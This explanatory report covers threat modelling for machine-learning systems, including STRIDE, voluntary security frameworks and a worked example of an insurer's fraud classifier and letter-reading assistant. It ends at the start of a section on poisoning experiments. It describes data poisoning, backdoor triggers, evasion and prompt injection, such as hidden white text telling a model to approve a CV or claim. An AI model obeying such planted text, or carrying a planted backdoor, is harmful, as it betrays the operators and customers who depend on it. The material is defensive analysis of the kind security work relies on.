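# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems and the adoption of voluntary AI security frameworks

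## Threat models, machine-learning systems and voluntary frameworks

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system, how they would do it and how its makers should respond. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) trace its structured techniques back more than 25 years, to a time when few people other than software developers used threat modelling.

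Machine learning changes threat modelling because a system's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples, so an attacker who can alter the examples may never need to touch the code. Standards bodies, governments and companies have published security frameworks for such systems. Many are voluntary, which leaves open how many organisations follow them and whether anybody checks.

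### The four questions

Most threat-modelling techniques answer one or more of four questions, according to OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a documentation effort by a software-security non-profit. In plain form:

- What are we building?
- What can go wrong?
- What will we do about it?
- Did we do the job well?

The questions come from Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, and their wording has changed over the years. His textbook's version, reproduced in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, opens with "What are you building?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers "What are we working on?", because "building" can lead a team to reopen the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The narrower wording suits machine learning, where a company often adapts a model that somebody else trained.

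Teams usually start with a diagram of the system and then look for threats, with or without a checklist. They can respond to a threat by mitigating the risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. If the company never uses the pictures again, it can stop collecting them so that it doesn't have to protect them.

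Judging the finished threat model is harder. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners ask only whether the team did a good *enough* job. In *Threat Modeling* (2006), Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft admitted that nobody had a well-established way to measure a threat model's quality.

### Assets, attackers and trust boundaries

Hernan and colleagues use an invented company, Fabrikam, as an example. Its sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a central server, which turns them into weekly reports. The assets, or things worth protecting, include the sales figures, the list of sales staff and the server's ability to finish its reports on time. A competitor would like to read the figures. An insider with legitimate access might want to change them, perhaps to conceal a suspicious sale or take credit for a colleague's.

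The next step is to draw a data flow diagram, with arrows for data in motion and symbols for programs, stored data, and outside people or systems. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. At Fabrikam, the line runs between the laptops and the server. It is better to show the laptops as outside parties with no internal detail, because an attacker does not have to run Fabrikam's software or follow its protocols, so the server must be able to handle any input.

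STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types to look for at each part of the diagram. Microsoft, where the checklist originated, still publishes definitions of all six.

| Threat type | Property at stake | Example at Fabrikam |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | Authentication | A rival's server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the sales files |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An attacker adds a false machine to the list of sales laptops |
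| Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies having done so |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to people with no right to it | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads the files as they cross the internet |
| Denial of service: making a system unusable for its proper users | Availability | An attacker cuts off the collection server on the last day of a quarter |
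| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that nobody granted | Authorisation | An outsider gets the collection program to run the outsider's own code |

A team does not have to check every part of a system for all six STRIDE threats. Programs are open to all six, but stored data and data in transit need checking only for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and outside people and systems only for spoofing and repudiation. In a note written at Microsoft, Shostack reported that developers found threats better with this sort of structure than by brainstorming alone. However, the method does not prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues warn that parts that are each safe from spoofing may become vulnerable when combined.

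### From training data to answers

Husky AI is a small image classifier that detects whether a photograph shows a husky. A security researcher built it and then set out to attack it. The researcher's analysis, in Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, began with a Microsoft tool that listed 96 possible threats, many of them repetitive. Husky AI passes through the same stages as a much larger system.

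Data collection comes first. Husky AI learned from pictures that its builder downloaded through the Bing search engine, so anyone whose picture appeared in the search results slightly influenced the training set. An attacker could also try to swap images during the download or change them later on disk. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, gather their data from all over the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that this gives attackers many more places to plant malicious data.

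During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce errors on the examples. An attacker at this stage might alter the training code, a third-party library that the code depends on, or the labels on the examples. Developers of large language models usually train in several rounds, starting with pre-training on a vast body of text and then fine-tuning on smaller, more carefully chosen sets. A different company may do the later rounds, and it inherits the effects of the earlier ones.

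Training produces a file of weights. An attacker can steal the model by copying this file, or replace it with an altered model by overwriting the file. Husky AI's builder accepted the risk of theft because only an upload limit on the code-sharing site GitHub had kept the weights from being public. A company that had spent heavily on training would worry much more about theft. The builder judged the file's protection against tampering to be weak.

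Developers deploy the model inside other software. Husky AI, for example, receives pictures through a web interface. A language model may search a company's documents, browse the web or run commands on a computer. Developers call a system that carries out tasks in this way an agent. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in these applications to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. If an attacker writes a command into a web page, the model may follow it.

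Queries and outputs are the last point of attack and the easiest to reach, because an attacker needs only an ordinary user's access to send inputs and study the answers. Outputs can also cause harm when other software turns them into commands and runs them without human oversight.

In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack saw the sources of training data as ordinary trust boundaries that belong on the threat-model diagram. However, he doubted that analysts using STRIDE would find attacks through doctored inputs without special training.

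Researchers have given the main attacks their own names.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training examples in order to change the model's behaviour | Influence over some of the training data |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a square of white pixels, is in the input | A way to influence training or the weights, and later a way to present the trigger |
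| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer | The ability to submit or change inputs |
| Prompt injection | Places text where a language model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction | Access to the prompt, or to a document or web page that the model will read |
| Model extraction | Recovers a model's parameters, or copies its behaviour, by querying it | Permission to send queries |
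| Membership inference | Works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data | Permission to send queries |

These families overlap. Poisoning the training data is a common way to plant a backdoor, but someone who controls the weights can plant one directly. Extraction often leads to other attacks, since an attacker who holds a copy of the model can study it at length and prepare stronger attacks on the original. Membership inference can reveal a person's diagnosis if the training data consists of, say, patients with a particular disease.

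Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the service, make it give wrong results, or obtain private information. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, where the attacker tries to bypass the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

For an engineer, a threat model is an analysis of one system. Kohnfelder and Shostack describe it as "the primary engineering record of the security analysis" of a design. The Husky AI write-up fits that description, as do documents published by the projects behind cURL, a tool for transferring data, and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

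In a research paper, "threat model" usually means a set of assumptions about an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides these into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal might be to cause any error, or a specific one, such as getting a malware detector to pass a malicious program as safe. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send queries. The paper advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy is a poor one.

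Capabilities need a limit, or the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers commonly set a distance measure *D* and a small budget *ε*. An altered input *x′* counts as an adversarial example if *D(x, x′) ≤ ε* and the model misclassifies it. For images, *ε* might be the most that any single pixel may change. One measure of robustness is then the average, over inputs *x* with correct answers *y*, of the worst loss *L* that an attacker can inflict on the model *f* within the budget:

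$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Researchers usually cannot compute that maximum exactly, so they estimate it using the strongest attacks they can devise. A weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

Threat models matter because security proofs are scarce in machine learning. Cryptographers can prove some schemes secure under certain conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and the case for most defences rests on tests. Those tests establish little unless they specify the attacker. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI systems in the physical world, success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and readers cannot directly compare rates obtained under different ones.

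The two meanings of "threat model" are easy to confuse. If a paper reports that an attack works nine times in ten, that figure applies to an attacker with the access and knowledge the paper assumes. Judging whether a particular hospital or bank faces such an attacker requires the engineer's kind of threat model. Carlini and colleagues raise the same doubt about a common example in their own field, the altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, because real attackers may have little financial reason to alter one. They still defend the artificial limits on pixel changes. A model that fails under those limits will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, although passing does not show that it would withstand such an attacker.

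### Voluntary frameworks and five stages of adoption

A voluntary framework is a published set of security practices that no law requires organisations to follow. The NIST taxonomy states in a footnote that its guidance creates no legal requirement and that following it provides no legal defence.

A framework can sound more binding than it is. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, states that developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage security risks, and that their threat modelling "should" address attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. In a standard, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to claim conformity, but no organisation has to make that claim. Customers can still press providers to comply, because ETSI also recommends that companies make sure their outside providers adhere to the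 standard.

To say that an organisation has "adopted" a framework can mean at least five things. Take an imaginary company that sells software for reading medical scans, and ETSI's provisions on threat modelling:

1. Awareness: the company's engineers have heard of the standard and know that somebody could poison their training scans.
2. Stated use: the company tells a customer, or ticks a box in a survey, that it follows the standard.
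3. Practice in place: the engineers have a written threat model that covers poisoned scans, and they revise it when they change the system's configuration.
4. Independent verification: outside testers with no stake in the result examine the threat model and try to break the product.
5. Measured effect: over several years, security tests and incident reports turn up fewer or less serious problems than they would have without the practice.

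Conformity assessment is any check that an organisation meets a standard's requirements, including a check it carries out on itself. Independent verification is narrower. ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformity. The standard recommends using outside testers ("should") but does not require it.

An organisation need not go through the stages in order. Shostack notes that people can do threat modelling without naming it, because they think of it as good engineering, so a company might already follow the practice without having heard of the framework. Measured effect is hard to establish. Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that severe vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years because no attacker has looked for them, and a company with no incidents may have been lucky.

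### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Questions about the attacks themselves call for analysis, experiments and incident reports. Analysis of a design can show where a checklist such as STRIDE still works and where it misses threats. An experiment shows that an attack is possible under its stated assumptions, but not how often such attacks happen in practice. Incident reports come closer to measuring frequency, but they cover only attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose.

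A framework's text shows which practices it sets out but not who follows them, so studying adoption requires other sources. Interviews can show whether practitioners have a practice in place and, if not, why, but they usually cover a small number of people. Surveys of organisations have much larger samples but mostly record awareness and stated use. Auditors who read companies' published documents can compare promises with disclosed practice, but they cannot see what a company keeps private. Laws and enforcement records show which duties are compulsory and whether any authority has acted on them. To measure a framework's effect, researchers would have to compare security outcomes at organisations that follow it with those at similar organisations that do not.

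## Analysis: where conventional threat modelling works for machine learning and where it fails

A hypothetical insurer uses two machine-learning components to handle household claims. A classifier, trained on several years of past claims, gives each new claim a fraud score. The insurer pays low-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to a human claims handler. A language-model assistant reads claimants' letters, summarises them for the claim file, looks up policies and can approve small payments. Brokers who submit claims for their customers can see the fraud scores. Every three months the insurer retrains the classifier on recent claims, labelling each one genuine or fraudulent according to how the case ended.

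### The insurer's data flows

Before drawing trust boundaries, the insurer's analyst has to decide which parts of the company can trust one another. The analyst can put data preparation, model development and model operation behind separate boundaries, as Jaal and Bahsi (2025) did in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* for a healthcare system that passes readings from patients' sensors to a model. They separated these stages partly because different teams may run them.

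| Data flow | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|
| Claim forms, photographs and letters go from claimants to the insurer | Public to company |
| Claim details go from the website to the classifier | Public-facing system to model operation |
| The text of a letter goes to the assistant together with the insurer's own instructions | Public to company, within a single prompt |
| The assistant's requests go to the policy records and the payment system | Assistant to systems that control money and personal data |
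| Closed claims and their labels go to the data team, then to the model's developers | Claims department to data preparation to model development |
| A new model file goes from the developers to the live system | Model development to model operation |
| Decisions go to claimants and fraud scores go to brokers | Company to public and partners |

### Applying STRIDE

The analyst now checks which of the six STRIDE threats apply to each part of the diagram. For a very large system, it is quicker to check only the flows that cross a boundary. This shortcut leaves out parts that exchange data only within their own boundary, because the analyst has assumed that they are safe from one another.

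| Threat type | What the analyst finds | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A criminal logs in with a claims handler's stolen password and approves payments | Two-step sign-in |
| Tampering | An intruder overwrites the classifier's file or changes labels in the claims database | Access controls and digital signatures |
| Repudiation | A developer replaces the live model and denies having done so | Logs that developers cannot edit |
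| Information disclosure | An intruder copies the classifier's weights, or personal details from claim files | Encryption and access controls |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the claims website with traffic after a storm | Spare capacity and limits on requests |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed photograph exploits a bug in the image software and runs the attacker's code | Software updates, and isolating the image software |

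These threats all involve getting round a permission, overloading a service or exploiting a bug, so an analyst could find them without knowing any machine learning. They also make up a large share of the total. Jaal and Bahsi identified 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of their healthcare system and classed ten of them as conventional.

A poorly drawn diagram can hide some of these threats. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier studies that drew the model as an outside party. An analyst using such a diagram would check the model only for spoofing and repudiation, and would miss the threats that somebody could alter or steal it. Jaal and Bahsi drew their store of trained models as a database, so their analysis covers both threats.

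### Attacks that break no rule

The same analyst would probably miss evasion, poisoned claims and membership inference.

A fraudster needs only the claim form to attempt evasion. The fraudster logs in under a real name, submits a well-formed claim and receives a decision, as any customer would. If the insurer refuses the claim, the fraudster tries again with the loss split in two or with a different cause of damage, until a claim scores low enough for automatic payment. The analyst would have checked only that the form authenticates its users and rejects malformed files.

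Poisoning takes longer. Suppose a fraud ring spends a year filing small false claims for leaking washing machines. The insurer pays them automatically, without investigation, so the claims enter the next training set labelled "genuine". The classifier learns that such claims are safe, and the ring starts filing large ones. An analyst checking the claims database for tampering would find that its access controls work and that every record matches what the claimant sent.

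A broker could carry out membership inference. A model may give unusually confident scores to records from its own training data, so a broker who submits a particular person's details might learn that this person has claimed before. The analyst would have looked for information disclosure in stored files and network traffic, but the broker is allowed to see the scores. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) treats membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security one, so a different team might handle it.

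The prediction that analysts would miss such attacks rests on practitioners' judgement, chiefly Shostack's, and not on a trial. The Husky AI exercise gives it some support. The researcher behind Embrace The Red already knew about the attacks and fitted most of them into STRIDE easily, but had trouble with doctored inputs and eventually called them spoofing. Others have classified them differently. Marshall and colleagues compare a targeted misclassification to elevation of privilege and a random one to denial of service, while Jaal and Bahsi treat evasion as tampering. An analyst who uses STRIDE as a checklist can easily overlook a threat that has no settled place on it.

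Shostack has pointed out that some of these attacks do break a rule. One of Microsoft's examples was an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a healthy scan looks abnormal, which supposedly took no special privileges. Shostack replied on the Shostack + Friends Blog that the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, which does take special privileges. A diagram would have shown this to be ordinary tampering. His argument works when attackers have to alter somebody else's data, but it doesn't help the insurer, because its claimants write the input themselves.

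### Adapting the method

Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has already poisoned their training data and compromised whoever supplied it. They then provide questions for a security review. One is who can contribute to the training data, which for the insurer is anyone with a policy. Another is whether the team could isolate bad data and go back to an earlier version of the model. In response to a question about raw confidence scores, the insurer would round the scores that brokers see or stop showing them.

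Shostack worried that such a heavy focus on review would make threat modelling something a security adviser does just before launch. He suggested asking the questions earlier and framing them as plans, such as what the team will do each time it takes on a new data source. The timing matters to the insurer because if nobody checks a sample of the automatically paid claims while the evidence is fresh, it will struggle to correct their labels a year later.

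Jaal and Bahsi kept STRIDE but supplemented it with published lists of attacks, including NIST's taxonomy and Microsoft's guidance. This gave them eight threats specific to machine learning alongside the ten conventional ones. Their study shows that STRIDE can accommodate these attacks once the analyst knows about them, but not that STRIDE would lead an analyst to them. Only four experts, all from the researchers' own professional networks, validated the results. They agreed that the threats were relevant, though they also mentioned insiders and backdoors as gaps.

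Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, begin with assets instead. Their method borrows failure mode and effects analysis from safety engineering, where engineers list the ways a part could fail before asking what might cause each failure. For the insurer's labelled claims, it would go roughly like this:

1. State what the asset is for. The labels tell the training algorithm which past claims were fraudulent.
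2. Ask how it could fail. Some labels could be wrong, because a handler made a mistake or because a fraud went unnoticed.
3. Name the security property at stake, which here is integrity.
4. Match the failure to a STRIDE threat, here tampering, and work out what an attacker would need in order to cause it.

The poisoned claims come up at step 2, before anyone asks about permissions. Step 4 would also show that digital signatures on incoming claim forms do not protect the labels, because the insurer adds the labels later.

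STRIDE-AI also redefines the usual security properties. It treats training data as confidential only if an observer of the trained model learns no more about a record than they would from a model trained with a random record in its place. By this definition, the broker's attack breaches confidentiality even though no file has leaked. Jaal and Bahsi, who propose an alternative, object that STRIDE-AI uses non-standard diagrams, that the link between the diagrams and the threats is unclear, and that security staff unfamiliar with safety engineering will find the method complex.

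The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, did much of the analysis in advance. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and lists 78 risks. Engineers are supposed to match the components to their own system and work through the list. Many of the risks can arise without an attacker. One is looping, where a model's outputs return as its inputs. The insurer has this problem because the classifier's automatic payments become labels for the next classifier. Another risk is metadata, the hidden details attached to a file. If most of the photographs in past frauds came from image websites, the classifier might learn to judge claims by camera details, which a fraudster can edit.

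In *Threat Model Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack welcomed the work but found the 78 risks hard to use. Some, such as data confidentiality and data storage, overlap. Others differ in kind, and the list puts attackers' actions beside the legal consequences of a failure. He saw the list as a library rather than a prompt, and the whole document as "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". He also noted that somebody could test how well it worked for its intended readers. BIML adapted the list to large language models in a 2024 follow-up.

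Microsoft's newer guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also starts with assets, including less tangible ones such as users' trust. It advises teams to decide early what a system must never do. The insurer might rule that the assistant can never change the bank account on a policy. The guidance also warns against ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, since a one-in-a-million failure may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. An insurer with 2,000 letters a day would see such a failure about once every 500 days, but an attacker who found it could trigger it again on purpose.

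### Goal, knowledge and capability

The insurer cannot tell from a list of threats which attackers to expect. An analyst who follows the research convention of stating an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities has to be specific about who the attackers are.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with an inflated claim | Get one claim paid | The outcomes of the customer's own claims | Can file a claim or two a year |
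| Fraud ring | Get many false claims paid | The outcomes of hundreds of claims | Can file under many names, forge receipts and influence future training data |
| Curious broker | Find out whether a particular person has claimed | Fraud scores, but nothing about the model's internals | Can submit many claims and compare the scores |
| Dishonest developer | Plant a backdoor or sell the model | Everything | Can change the data, the code and the weights |

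The table shows that no single defence will stop every attacker. Hiding the scores stops the broker but not the developer. A limit on claims per customer would do little to stop a ring that uses hundreds of names.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looks more closely at capabilities, asking whether the attacker has to start from an existing input and what the finished input must preserve. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop or re-film the picture as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can write any email that delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face has no such limits. The insurer's fraudster is closest to the spammer, since the claim can be anything that describes a loss the policy covers. If a handler will read it, it must also look plausible.

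Without the usual research limit of a small change to an existing input, the fraudster's problem looks like this:

$$\max_{x \in A}\; P\big(f(x)=\text{pay}\big)\,v(x) - c(x)$$

Here *A* is the set of claims the fraudster can file, *f* is the insurer's decision process, *v(x)* is the payout and *c(x)* is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of getting caught. Claim *x* does not have to resemble any earlier claim. Without changing the classifier, the insurer can shrink *A* by asking for receipts, lower *v* by capping automatic payments, and raise *c* by investigating claims at random.

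Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can then train on examples of it. The insurer gets some of this advantage each time it retrains, but only from the frauds it has recognised.

### Are academic attackers realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues developed their scheme to criticise research on defences against doctored inputs. They found that more than fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change. The usual mathematical measures for limiting the change also don't capture what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by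 one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large change under those measures.

Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign, which researchers had shown an image classifier could misread if carefully designed stickers were placed on it. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about malware. Malware writers have no reason to make small changes to a random existing program when they can rewrite their own in any way that keeps it working.

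In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined what attackers do in practice. A gradient measures how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective changes, but calculating it exactly requires the model's internals. On their poster for the paper, they argue that plentiful real-world evidence points to attackers using simple tactics instead. Their supporting material includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages and entries from a 2021 anti-phishing contest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises their result as a failure to identify any real attacker who computes gradients.

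*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the criticism for systems that monitor networks for intruders. Real attackers cannot see the gradients of such a system, and its owners did not design it to answer outsiders' queries. The insurer is more exposed to such queries, because every claimant eventually receives a decision and a fraud ring can collect hundreds of them.

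One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. A gradient makes the search more efficient, but the vulnerability exists either way. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection also considers simple, blind changes to be the most practical attacks. The argument by Apruzzese and colleagues therefore gives the insurer no reason to stop worrying about evasion, but it suggests that the insurer should expect trial and error on the claim form before gradient-based attacks.

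Another reply is that unrealistic attackers are useful for testing, as Carlini and colleagues argued when they defended artificial limits on pixel changes. This is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't justify treating the results as a forecast. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, but ask anyone who claims a security motive to give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker that fit the rules of the test.

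The lack of known cases of attackers computing gradients is also limited evidence that they don't do it. A victim may not notice a doctored input, and even one who does can't see how the attacker made it.

### Four claimed differences from ordinary software

People who believe that machine learning needs its own threat modelling usually point to some combination of four differences.

#### Legitimate inputs can be attacks

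This is true of the insurer, but fraudsters fooled human claims handlers long before there were classifiers, and Gilmer and colleagues note that attackers can also deceive hand-written programs. Machine learning makes the weakness harder to see. If the insurer used a written rule that flagged claims above £5,000, anyone reading the rule would realise that a claim for £4,990 gets through. A trained classifier may have thousands of such gaps, and nobody can find them by reading its weights. Gilmer and colleagues add that a model's failures may not resemble those of people or ordinary software, and that the model may score well on test data despite them.

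#### Training data acts partly like code

Because a model's behaviour comes from its training examples, McGraw and colleagues call data the most important aspect of securing a machine-learning system. The comparison between data and code has limits, though. A reviewer can work out what a line of code does, but the effect of one training example depends on all the others and is usually tiny. Ordinary programs also depend on data that an attacker can alter, such as configuration files.

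The comparison is still useful for deciding who should have access. A company would not normally let strangers edit its code, but the insurer has to let strangers write its training data because they are its customers. Data is also hard to remove. McGraw and colleagues point out that if the law requires a company to delete someone's records, traces may remain in the trained model, and retraining it without those records may be the only sure way to remove them.

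#### A flaw often has no patch

When programmers find a bug, they can usually correct the faulty lines and send out an update. The insurer can't do this with its classifier, because no separate part of it makes it treat washing-machine claims as genuine. The insurer has to find the false claims, relabel them and retrain the model, and the new model may make different mistakes. Marshall and colleagues say that once a company discovers that a malicious supplier has backdoored a model, it can trust neither the model nor any training data from that supplier.

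But Microsoft exaggerates the contrast when it claims that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. Teams have always been able to accept or transfer a risk, and the Husky AI write-up says that no mitigation is ever total. Companies can also protect a flawed model with measures outside the model. The insurer, for example, could send all washing-machine claims to a human handler the same afternoon.

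#### Language models do not separate instructions from data

Prompt injection shows the difference from ordinary software most clearly. In a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of a command into a web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

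A language model has no equivalent mechanism, because it only predicts what comes next in the text. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. A claimant could do the same to the insurer with white text on a white page. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the developers' instructions, or by marking outside text as data. Filtering out known phrases is less promising because an attacker can always reword them. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, though he presents this as likely rather than proven.

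David C advises treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with special powers that an outsider can trick it into misusing. Designers should limit those powers with ordinary software rules that the model cannot override. One simple way is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the assistant reads a claimant's letter, it should be able to do only what that claimant could do. It could look up the claimant's policy but not a neighbour's, and it couldn't approve a payment. If the insurer can't accept the remaining risk, David C's advice implies that it should not use a language model for the job.

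Conventional threat modelling suits this kind of redesign well. The data flow diagram already shows the assistant's connection to the payment system, and an analyst who checked that connection for elevation of privilege would ask why a component that reads strangers' letters can spend money. The analyst would be wrong, however, to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. David C reports that many security professionals with web application experience make this mistake.

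### Does machine learning need its own threat modelling?

Novack's *Threat Modeling AI Systems* describes security practitioners who believe "There's nothing new here" and see AI security as ordinary security for a new type of application. Novack was announcing a course on the subject for Shostack's consultancy and had a commercial reason to disagree, but there are good arguments for the practitioners' position.

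Attackers tend to choose the easiest route. In guidance on attacks against machine learning, Marshall and colleagues say that it is still easier to compromise the software beneath a model than to attack the learning itself. The guidance dates from 2019, but Microsoft still refers developers to it. A criminal with a stolen handler's password can approve a false claim immediately, without spending a year poisoning the classifier. Many attacks on models also depend on conventional ones. Jaal and Bahsi give the example of an attacker who wants to copy a model by querying it and must first get round the limits on queries. If the insurer controlled access and kept good logs, it would prevent or detect several attacks on the model.

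Microsoft's guidance gives a "traditional parallel" for nearly all the attacks it lists. A poisoned training set resembles a server that an intruder has secretly taken over, and a backdoored model resembles a compromised software update. If the parallels hold, a separate discipline for machine-learning threats would mostly add new vocabulary. It could also do harm by moving the work to specialists who work separately from the engineers. Shostack has come to believe that failing to integrate security into the main development work is sure to produce insecure designs.

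By contrast, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue in *FRAME* that traditional risk assessment cannot handle the particular challenges of attacks on machine learning. They were introducing their own framework, so their judgement of the old ones carries limited weight. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes many ways to attack a model, including through its training data, training process and even the goals its developers use to validate it. It also notes that the parts of an AI system often run on separate cloud services, but the same is true of much ordinary software.

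The insurer's case is a stronger objection to the argument that attackers will prefer conventional routes, which assumes that attacking the model is harder. That is probably true for a thief who wants the model's weights. But an insurance fraudster already files claims, and rewording one until it passes is easier than stealing a password and carries less risk of a conviction for hacking. Conventional routes are likely to be easier where outsiders have little contact with a model, but less likely to be where the public supplies its inputs and sees its decisions.

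The traditional parallels also describe an attack's consequences better than its cause. If the insurer records evasion as "elevation of privilege", an engineer will check the permissions and find nothing wrong with them. The useful responses are changes to the training data, the payment limits and the amount of human review.

The evidence therefore favours keeping the conventional process and teaching analysts a longer list of threats. The four questions, the diagram and the trust boundaries all work for the insurer, and STRIDE finds the weaknesses the insurer should probably fix first. The insurer would still need somebody who knows about evasion, poisoning, membership inference and prompt injection, and understands that some of these attacks have no complete defence. That person might suggest having handlers investigate a random sample of the automatically paid claims, which would catch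 some of the frauds the classifier misses and correct their labels before the next round of training.

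## Experiments on poisoned training data

In the insurer example, a fraud ring filed small false claims so that the insurer's next classifier would approve large ones. Experiments can show whether such attacks work and how much false data they need. Researchers train one model on clean data and another on the same data with poisoned examples added, then compare the two.

### How poisoning works

Poisoning puts one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker picks a small set of examples *P*. The developer, who doesn't know about them, trains on *P* together with the clean examples *C*:

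$$\min_{|P|\le k} A\big(\hat\theta_P\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_P=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in C\cup P}L(\theta,z)$$

The second half is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the total error *L* over all the examples. In the first half, the attacker chooses up to *k* examples to minimise *A*, which measures how far the resulting model is from what the attacker wants. For the fraud ring, *A* is low when the classifier approves large claims for leaking washing machines.

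Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every possible *P*, which is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers instead write the poisoned examples by hand or generate them with a simple rule or another language model, then train on them and measure the result. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that better-chosen examples would also fail.

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of flipping the labels on training examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They found that it roughly follows a power law:

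$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, *C* is a constant, and *Δ* is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They prove that under standard smoothness assumptions *a* should equal 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with the model's size and the length of training.

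Other attackers want to change only particular answers, such as which of two car makers a chatbot recommends. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model answers normally unless its input contains the trigger.

### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to describe an attacker's power as the share of the training data they could poison, often 0.1%. That made large models look safer, because developers train them on more data and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

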